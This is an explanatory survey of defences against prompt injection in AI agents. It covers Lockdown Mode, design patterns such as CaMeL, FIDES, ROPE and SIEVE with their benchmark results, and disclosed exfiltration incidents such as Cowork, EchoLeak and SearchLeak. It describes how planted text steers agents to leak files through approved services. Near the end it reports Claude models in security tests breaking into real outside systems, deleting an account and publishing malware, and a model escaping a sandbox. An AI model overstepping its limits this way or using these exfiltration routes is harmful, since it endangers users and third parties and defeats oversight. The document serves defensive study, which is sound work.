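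OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, sets out what changes:

- ChatGPT browses only cached pages.
- It may not show images in ordinary responses, and it does not retrieve them from the web.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, is unavailable. So is agent mode.
- Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.
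- On personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in a connected app, where these conflict with its protections.

Each of these features could carry a request to an outside server. Cached browsing removes this risk because, according to OpenAI, no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. ChatGPT's memory, image generation and conversation sharing still work. The setting does not affect network access in Codex.

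On accounts that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every connected app. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI ranks the choices by their risk of exfiltration:

| Risk | Permission | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | OpenAI recommends enabling only trusted apps |
| High | Writing through a trusted app where many people, or an unknown group, may see the result | An attacker might be among them |
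| Medium | Writing through a trusted app where few people can see the result | Everyone who can see it must be trustworthy |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | It changes nothing, but can supply sensitive data for an attacker to steal |
| Medium | Searching an index that administrators manage | It avoids some live requests, but can still expose sensitive data |

The ranking of write actions depends on who can see the result. Adding a note to a private task list and adding one to a page that outside contractors can open may both be write actions in the same trusted app, but in the second case a hijacked agent could publish a secret without contacting any unfamiliar server. Nothing on the list counts as low risk. Even an app that can only read may bring in data that the agent could leak through another app, so administrators have to consider the permissions together.

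OpenAI says the setting does not stop planted text from reaching ChatGPT through a cached page or an uploaded file, and that such text can make its answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the setting will prevent all data leaks, because connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques may still pose a risk. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat.

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits are deterministic and do not rely on an AI system that a clever attack could subvert. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against determined attempts to steal their data. This is consistent with OpenAI's view that most people do not need the setting, if the reason is that few attackers will target them. That view is less reassuring for someone who keeps medical or financial records in an ordinary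 account.

### Reviews, cached injections and missing answers

An internal knowledge base can expose an agent to prompt injection if outsiders can write to it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the furniture retailer's documents as low risk, but only on the assumption that they do not include product reviews. If the retailer adds reviews so that the chatbot can describe how customers like a sofa, the chatbot's read permissions stay the same, but any customer can now add text to the knowledge base. A rule that lets the chatbot read the whole knowledge base then no longer defends against injection.

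The remedy is to apply the restriction to smaller units. Ma and colleagues note that a single tool result can combine fields the platform maintains with text an attacker can write, so a program that trusts the whole result may accept values the attacker planted. Their system labels the parts separately. In a bank's records, for example, the bank supplies the date and amount of a payment, but the person who made the payment may have written the reference line. The retailer could likewise keep reviews out of the chatbot's context but include prices and dimensions.

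A cached page can still contain an injection, because a stranger wrote it even if it came from OpenAI's own servers with no live request. Caching can even make the injection last longer, since the old copy may remain after the site's owner removes the planted text. The destination restriction still prevents the injected instructions from using browsing to send anything to the attacker, but the user may get a false answer. A cache also works as a source restriction only if someone controls what goes into it.

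A source can be accurate and free of planted text but still not cover the user's question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a user who takes the antidepressant sertraline and asks the medication chatbot whether paracetamol is safe for a headache. The chatbot is allowed to use only information from the leaflet. If the leaflet does not cover the combination, the model may still answer from its training, because restricting sources controls what enters the context but cannot remove what the model has learned. Even advice to see a doctor could be a legal problem, since it is medical advice that does not come from the leaflet.

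One of their designs has the model find the relevant passages and shows the user only those. Every word then comes from the leaflet, though a manipulative user might still get the model to leave out a warning. The user also gets no answer when no passage applies. In their design for a related chatbot that diagnoses patients, the agent first searches a trusted database, then asks a doctor if it finds no suitable response. Restricting sources can stop an agent from using a bad one, but when the approved sources don't contain an answer, someone has to provide the answer or tell the user that there isn't one.

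### What the limits cost

Cached pages go out of date. OpenAI warns that search results in Lockdown Mode may be limited, unavailable or stale. Stale results matter far more to someone checking tonight's train times than to someone researching the history of a law. Caching can also make results stale without improving security. Anthropic caches fetched pages to improve performance, so Claude may receive an old version of a page even when nobody has restricted its access to the live web.

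Users also lose features, often the ones that made them want an agent. Lockdown Mode removes deep research, agent mode and ChatGPT's shopping and personal finance features. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a coding agent becomes significantly less usable if it may consult only trusted documentation and code. Some browser restrictions go further than security requires. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Brave, Edge, Firefox and the ordinary mode of ChatGPT Atlas withheld embedded frames from the agent even when the frames came from the same origin as the page. A summary could therefore leave out part of the site's own content.

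Ma and colleagues measured how much work agents can still do under different restrictions, using AgentDyn, a set of simulated tasks in which the agent often has to find information as it works. With no attack and no defence, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks. Under three earlier defences, DRIFT, PFI and Progent, it completed 18.3%, 15.0% and 6.7% respectively. GPT-4o-mini, which Alhindi also used, is dated, so the gaps between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves.

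They say the difficulty arises because an agent often needs information from channels that an attacker can also use. To pay an invoice, for instance, an agent must read the amount from a document that an outsider wrote. Their system lets the agent read such documents but restricts which sources may supply the values for sensitive actions, adjusting those restrictions to each request. With this system, the agent completed 36.7% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% when the agent had no defence.

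## Letting untrusted text supply content without choosing actions

An agent that pays invoices has to read documents written by outsiders, so its designer cannot keep untrusted text out but can restrict what that text influences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs that stop untrusted input from triggering consequential actions, meaning those that harm the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, an agent that has read such input must have no access to tools that could corrupt or expose data. Its answers also need limits, because a link in an answer can carry private data out, and the wording can misdirect another agent that reads it later. These limits prevent the agent from taking on arbitrary tasks, a loss the researchers accept in exchange for security.

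### Control flow and data flow

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to email and a calendar to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. In one of the designs, the assistant writes a plan before it reads anything:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Email the result to John's address.

A program then carries out these two steps and no others. If an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, those instructions cannot make the assistant delete an event or write to someone else, because the plan contains neither action. They can still change the message, so John might receive a schedule that omits a meeting or includes a link to the attacker's website.

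The plan protects the control flow, which is the choice and order of actions, but not the data flow, which is the values passed from one action to the next. Those values include a tool's arguments, such as the recipient and body of an email. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides injections into control-flow manipulation, which makes an agent call a tool it would not otherwise have called, and data-flow manipulation, which corrupts the arguments of a call.

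John's address is safe only because it was in the plan before the assistant opened the calendar. If the user had asked the assistant to send the schedule to whoever is hosting the three o'clock meeting, the address would have come from the calendar, and an outsider might have been able to choose it.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to separate untrusted text from an agent's choices.

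In the action-selector pattern, the model reads a request, picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A customer-service chatbot might only be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. Text in the order record cannot steer the model because the model never receives it. For the same reason, the chatbot cannot summarise the order or answer questions about it. The customer's own message can still influence which actions the model picks.

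The schedule example uses the plan-then-execute pattern. Tool results return to the agent, but they cannot add a step to the plan. An attacker can still influence the arguments of the tool calls, and can influence the plan itself if the user has pasted the attacker's text into the request.

The map-reduce pattern suits tasks that involve many documents. If a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, the system gives each file to a separate model that can do nothing harmful and returns only yes or no to whether the file matches. A final step combines the answers, using either ordinary code or a model that receives only output in a checked format, such as a number. A malicious file can cause itself to be counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect the result for any other file. This protection disappears if the model that writes the email also reads the matching files,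 because any instructions in them would then reach a model with tools.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can use by name without seeing their contents. When the privileged model calls for an email to the address in a variable, ordinary code fills in the address. An attacker therefore can't give instructions to the privileged model, but might cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, and the code would send the email there.

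In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole task as a computer program. For the schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the result, and emails it to John. Software can then trace every value through the program, which is the basis of CaMeL, described below. On its own, the pattern protects the same things as a fixed plan, so an injection can still alter the body of the email.

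The context-minimization pattern guards against injections in the user's message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include text meant to get a large discount. The chatbot turns the message into a database query, and the program deletes the message before the chatbot writes its reply. The customer's text can then no longer influence the reply directly, though it may already have influenced the query. Text planted in the database would still reach the model.

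### How CaMeL traces values

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on where each value came from. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare it with similar systems. CaMeL handles a request as follows:

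1. A privileged model turns the request into a program without seeing any data from tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value that a quarantined model extracts from a document keeps the document's tags.
4. Before a tool call that has consequences, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy.
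5. If the policy does not allow the call, the system can ask the user to endorse it.

These tags close a gap in the dual LLM pattern. If a quarantined model extracts an attacker's address from a document, the address is tagged as untrusted, and a policy can block email to it. In the schedule example, John's address passes because it came from the user's side. Whether the message body passes depends on the policy. If the body must come from trusted sources, the email would be blocked, since outsiders can write calendar entries. A rule that only requires John to be allowed to read the contents would let the email through, along with any false entries.

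The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that only change text, such as a planted passage that makes a summary misleading. It also demonstrates leaks through side channels, in which an observer learns something private from the program's behavior, for example from whether it stops with an error. The tags do not catch these leaks because no private value is sent to the observer directly.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

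Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that also tracks where data came from but lets the agent revise its plan as it works. Every piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

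$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

FIDES labels data with who may see it, and combined data keeps the restrictions of every part. For example, if John and Priya may both see one meeting but only John may see another, only John may see a schedule that contains both. FIDES also labels the agent's context. Once untrusted text enters the context, FIDES treats everything the model then produces as untrusted, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

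Ordinary code checks two policies before a tool call:

- Trusted action: the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only if every recipient is entitled to read it.

The second policy limits who can learn anything from a message, though an injection can still trigger one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of the two conditions for tools that send data out. A user can then deliberately tell John about a private appointment, but an injection cannot make the agent share the appointment with someone who has no right to see it.

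FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted by storing untrusted tool results in variables. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about its contents. The planner can also read the text itself, but it can then no longer take most consequential actions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and add any meeting request to the calendar. The planner's next step depends only on whether there is a request, so the quarantined model returns a yes or a no. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy can let the agent act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. An attacker can still add a bogus meeting to the calendar but cannot make the agent send a payment or an email instead.

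FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in its flexibility. CaMeL's planner never receives what the tools return, so it cannot revise its plan in response. FIDES can, but doing so restricts its later actions. FIDES also doesn't prevent indirect leaks, because someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may infer something about the private data that led to them. Costa and colleagues judged a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

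### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its four environments are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. The first version contained 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing the tasks with the goals in each environment gave 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 pairings in the benchmark.

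The benchmark places each injection where an outsider could plausibly have written it. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the environment, for example whether the money moved. A language model would be a poor judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The main measures are the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without attacks, and the share of attacks that succeed.

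According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues report 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none once code enforced the policies. FIDES with its policy checks switched off let 21 attacks through, because its planner could still open variables and read the untrusted text inside. A simpler planner that could never open a variable let none through even without policy checks, but it completed fewer tasks than FIDES did without them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

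| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the drop in completed tasks came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. When the researchers switched to o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are now old, so the drop is probably smaller today. But even a better model cannot complete every task, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

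The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the injections would be. A company that deploys such a system has to work out for itself where injections could appear. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

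Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like the one in the table make these systems look worse than they are, because the defended agent has to finish without human help while the undefended one acts as if a person had approved everything it did. Real products often ask for approval before consequential actions, so a fairer test would count the approvals each agent needs. By that measure, a basic label system cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. It cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9, and with no approvals available it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

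Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. This makes the single decision more important, because if the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent will carry it out as a trusted instruction. The researchers measured approvals only in tests without attacks, and assumed that the user would say yes.

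Wen and colleagues found that isolation need not reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Their system, AgentSys, gives each tool call to a worker agent with its own context and returns only values in a declared format. On AgentDojo, it completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent, and 0.78% of attacks succeeded. With isolation but none of AgentSys's other checks, 2.19% of attacks succeeded.

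They also measured how the timing of an injection affects an undefended agent. On tasks with four rounds of tool use, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time if the injection arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. An early injection has more chances to work because it stays in the context. Returning only short, formatted values removes most of that exposure, though a value in the right format can still be false.

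### Attacks that alter the requested task

AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something the user never asked for. An attacker can instead alter the task the user did ask for, which Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call task tampering in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim for $1,074.99. If the agent pays the larger sum, it has used the right tool for the right task and paid the right person, but the amount is wrong.

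They count text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. For example, the buyer has no right to set the refund. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. Checking where a value came from cannot catch this kind of lie.

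The benchmark has 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that lead to the same harm by different means. Some target the agent's objective, as ordinary injections do. Others make false claims about the rules, the available actions, the consequences of an action, the meaning of a record or the current situation.

The defences they tested include DRIFT and Progent, which compare tool calls with a plan or a set of rules that a model writes for the task. DRIFT also has a filter that removes suspected instructions from tool results. A further defence, from *ARGUS* (2026), permits a state-changing action only if a complete chain of harmless evidence supports it. Averaged over five models, the results in per cent were:

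| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 95.3 |
| Progent | 15.4 | 74.9 |
| *ARGUS* | 9.8 | 78.9 |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0 | 88.9 |
| DRIFT's filter only | 6.6 | 98.0 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 13.3 |

Progent barely helped, and DRIFT's checks on tool calls added nothing to its filter. A tampered call uses a tool the task needs, so it looks legitimate to a system that mainly checks which tools the agent calls. In a closer look at two models, Progent and DRIFT blocked fewer than 10% of the tampered calls the agents attempted. With DRIFT's filter, attacks on the agent's objective succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but false claims about the current state still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Such claims contain no obvious instruction and read like ordinary data.

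CaMeL resisted every type of attack about equally well because its policies required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields. This is good evidence that checking the source of a value works against tampering as well as against ordinary injections. But CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the tasks, and an agent that rarely completes tasks gives an attacker few chances to tamper with them. Zhang and colleagues wrote CaMeL's policies and labels for this test themselves, so better ones might have let it complete more tasks.

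Ma and colleagues similarly found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where an agent often cannot plan its actions in advance. Its 77% on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles such tasks.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Narisetty and colleagues point out that developers of defences outside the model have mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks. Injection detectors once had similar results, until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let the attackers adapt. An attacker can defeat a detector by finding wording it does not recognise, but a deterministic check is in theory harder to defeat because the attacker has to cause harm through a call that the policy permits.

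Progent enforces its rules with ordinary code, but its weakest part is the language model that writes the rules and can loosen them after reading tool results. Adaptive injections tested this weakness by presenting the attacker's action as a routine step that already had permission. On average, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence, 4.2% against Progent, and 2.6% against Progent when the injections were adaptive.

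This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The researchers, who work for a company that develops security tools for agents, used one style of attack on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Their softer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey the injection, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. In the workspace environment, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack results. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

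Ma and colleagues ran a harder test with AutoDojo, their group's own program, which rewrites an injection over six rounds in response to the defence. On AgentDyn, attacks on Progent succeeded more than 12% of the time with two of the three models they tried. DRIFT did worse, with attack success rising from 7.1% to 28.5% on the model Qwen3-235B. In both systems, a model that has read untrusted text helps to decide what the agent may do. A check outside the agent can therefore still be fooled by clever wording if it depends on a model that reads the attacker's text.

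### ROPE's rules for each request

Adaptive attacks had almost no effect on ROPE, the system Ma and colleagues built, because no part of it that makes decisions reads untrusted text. It works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, developers list the sensitive parameters of each tool, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each a default rule about where its value may come from.
2. When a request arrives, a model called the router reads the request and some trusted account details. It adjusts the rules to fit the task, for example by accepting values from a sender the user has named.
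3. As the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of everything it reads.
4. When the agent proposes a state-changing call, ordinary code checks each sensitive value against its rule.

If $x_p$ is the value the agent proposes for parameter $p$, and $\text{Adm}(p)$ is the set of values that the rule for $p$ currently accepts, ROPE allows the call only if

$$x_p \in \text{Adm}(p) \quad \text{for every sensitive parameter } p.$$

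A rule about origin requires the value to appear whole in text from an accepted source. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the platform's records of origin are accurate and the list of parameters is complete, no value found only in text an attacker can write will pass such a rule. They also prove that rewording untrusted text cannot change the decision about a given value. Neither result guarantees that the agent picks the right value. If the user's records contain two payees, an injection might still cause the agent to pay the wrong one.

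A weak router can undo some of this protection by loosening the rules too much. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Gemini-3-Flash as the router, attack success on AgentDyn rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default cut attack success to zero with every router. But with the cheaper routers, the agent then completed only 15–18% of tasks, about half as many as when Opus was the router and could loosen defaults.

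Across all tests, 51 standard attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in what the agent told its user, which no check on tool calls can prevent. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a legitimate recipient. The schedule example has the same weakness, because the address is safe but the body of the message has to be free text. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value come from a source that the attacker could write to.

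ROPE also blocks some legitimate requests for that last reason. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. An attacker could have written the same kind of document, so ROPE blocked the payment. Of 411 task runs without an attack, 215 failed. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of the failed runs, and in 83 of those 96, the value the agent needed came only from text that an attacker could have written.

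### SIEVE's three-way decision

SIEVE, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *SIEVE*, uses a model to judge such cases instead of refusing them all. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and draws up a graph of the expected tool calls and the source of each argument. If a proposed call matches the graph and code can confirm every argument, SIEVE runs it. It sends anything else to a second stage, which calculates a score:

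$$S = 0.1\,S_{\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,S_{\text{need}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{source}} + 0.1\,(1 - S_{\text{risk}})$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A language model supplies $S_{\text{need}}$, its estimate of whether the task requires the action. The other terms measure how closely the agent's justification matches the request, how reliable the source is, and how much harm the tool could do. SIEVE blocks the action at a score of 0.5 or less, approves it at 0.8 or more, and asks the user if the score is in between.

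With these weights, the model's rating largely determines the outcome. A rating of 0 keeps an action's score at or below 0.3, so SIEVE always blocks it. SIEVE never outright blocks an action rated 1, however risky the tool, because the score is then at least 0.7. The model's input includes the agent's history, including any untrusted text in it, so the second stage has no guarantee like ROPE's against rewording.

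SIEVE still performed well on AgentDojo, cutting attack success from 12.0% to 0.34%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.6% of tasks, against 89.7% with no defence. The current version of the paper adds results on AgentLure, a benchmark from *ARGUS* in which agents have to work out what to do from what they read. There, SIEVE cut attack success from 33.1% to 5.9%, and the agent completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Attack success rose to 7.5% when an attacker model that knew the scoring rule rewrote each injection once, which is a milder test than AutoDojo's six rounds. The tests also used a model in place of real users to answer SIEVE's questions, and that model had seen only the original request.

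Liang and colleagues found that all 19 standard attacks that succeeded on AgentLure did so because the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an email, calendar event or other document, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in an event called "Introductory Meeting", and the attacker had replaced that item with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. Nothing the agent could read showed the original instruction. Asking the user might not have helped, since the user may never have seen it. The agent or the user would need independent evidence, such as an authenticated copy of the event, to tell the two versions apart.

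## How limits on sources and destinations have failed

Restrictions have failed in real products and live test systems as well as on benchmarks. Often the code worked as designed, but the designers had wrongly assumed that data sent to an approved service would stay with approved people, that an open network connection was closed, or that a rule written for people browsing the web would also work for an agent.

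### Approved services that pass data to strangers

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. The virtual machine can open only the folders the user selects and contact only internet domains on an approved list. On 14 January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way around the list.

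The list had to include Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot run without it. But the API also stores files in whichever account the request specifies. A planted document in the user's folder could therefore make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. According to Anthropic, the program that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it was going to an approved address. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack, and Anthropic's description of it mentions no customers who lost files.

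Anthropic's fix is a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry that machine's session token, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would have Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. The check has to run on the user's machine because a request from Cowork looks the same on the server as one from any other program that uses the API.

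Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of every function available at that domain. Let $D$ be the set of allowed domains, $F(d)$ the functions that domain $d$ offers, and $P(f)$ the people and servers that can receive data through function $f$. Data from the agent can then reach everyone in

$$\bigcup_{d \in D}\;\bigcup_{f \in F(d)} P(f).$$

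An administrator writes only $D$, but the user's safety depends on the whole expression. In Cowork's case, one function at one trusted company could deliver files to anyone with an account there.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a related weakness in 2025, but the approved service forwarded the data instead of storing it. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential material without the employee clicking anything. Copilot could not send email, but the app displaying its answers loaded images automatically, and an image's address can carry data.

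Microsoft had anticipated this and allowed images only from approved domains. The restriction stopped images from loading directly from an attacker's server. But one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request, so it could relay the data outward. A classifier meant to detect injections and a filter meant to remove external links had also missed the attack.

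Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and GCVE (2025), a public register of software flaws, lists no exploitation either. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing certain links and images from outside messages and adding an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. That option restores a source restriction, but Copilot's answers may then leave out relevant mail.

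The same assumption failed again a year later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a flaw that the security firm Varonis found in Copilot's Enterprise Search and disclosed in June 2026. The relay was an image-search feature of Bing, another approved Microsoft service. Once the victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address, an attacker could obtain anything the search could reach, including login codes that were still valid. Microsoft again repaired its servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

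Limits on reading can fail in a similar way, because an approved path may lead to a file that is off limits. Anthropic warns that a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it. The program has to work out where the link leads before checking whether the agent may open the file.

### Limits that were not in force

In the four security-test incidents that Anthropic eventually judged to be misaligned behaviour, a ban on internet access was stated in the prompts but not enforced. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

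Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Neither company noticed until July 2026, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A much wider search then found nothing else as serious. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

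Anthropic's September assessment examines what each model did with signs that its targets were real:

| Model | Known harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | Treated nearly everything as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted a user's account | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it had permission |
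| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away as features of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one organisation's systems | Decided the internet was a replica, but stopped after recognising a real company |

The tool results gave Mythos 5 plenty of evidence that it was working with real systems. When Anthropic showed each result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the history, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning included that conclusion for about 1% of its actions.

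Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same rate as without the added signs. It stopped using that route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays.

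Evidence about permission changed Opus 4.7's behavior much more than evidence that the company was real. In replays of its attack, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

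The table probably makes the internal research model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to stop much sooner, after accidentally making its target unreachable. It used a command to end the task, but the command failed because the test had a second configuration error in addition to the open network. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended.

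Falsely telling a model that a limit is in place may be worse than telling it nothing. A model told it has no internet access can take a working connection as proof that the internet it sees is fake. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have contributed to Mythos 5's behavior. But in the replays, Mythos 5 often continued after acknowledging that the target might be real, which suggests the statement was not the whole cause.

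Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and introduced several changes:

- Testers check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and that the task has a solution.
- Prompts state which systems are in scope and give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
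- A classifier blocks attempts to escape the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It does the same if the model unexpectedly gains internet access.

An instruction not to use the internet still holds if someone misconfigures the network, unlike a claim that there is no internet. The checks are also worth having because such errors are not rare. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

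A limit can also take effect too late. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code run before the user had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the folder's settings at startup, and whoever wrote them could use them to launch a program. Anthropic now delays reading the settings until the user has agreed, and mentions no known victims. Similarly, in SearchLeak, Copilot made its output safe only after the browser had begun to display it.

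These cases differ from the one that prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That environment was sealed, so checking its configuration would not have been enough, and it needed stronger isolation software.

### Browser rules written for people

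The same-origin policy keeps websites from reading one another's data, but it has never prevented users from copying text between them, because the browser treats that as the user's choice. The policy does not account for browser agents, which can carry information between sites as a user can but can also take instructions from a page, much as a script takes them from a programmer.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026 and found this gap in four: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. In each, the agent could read pages from other sites embedded in the page it was visiting, so the protection between the two sites depended on whether the agent could resist an injection. In Atlas, the researchers stole data from an embedded page through the outer page, and vice versa. A malicious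 advertisement, for example, might steal from the webmail page it is embedded in. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

The researchers used their own accounts and test pages, so nobody lost data. They demonstrated the full theft only in Atlas. The other three browsers gave their agents the access an attack would need, but those agents refused the researchers' simple injections.

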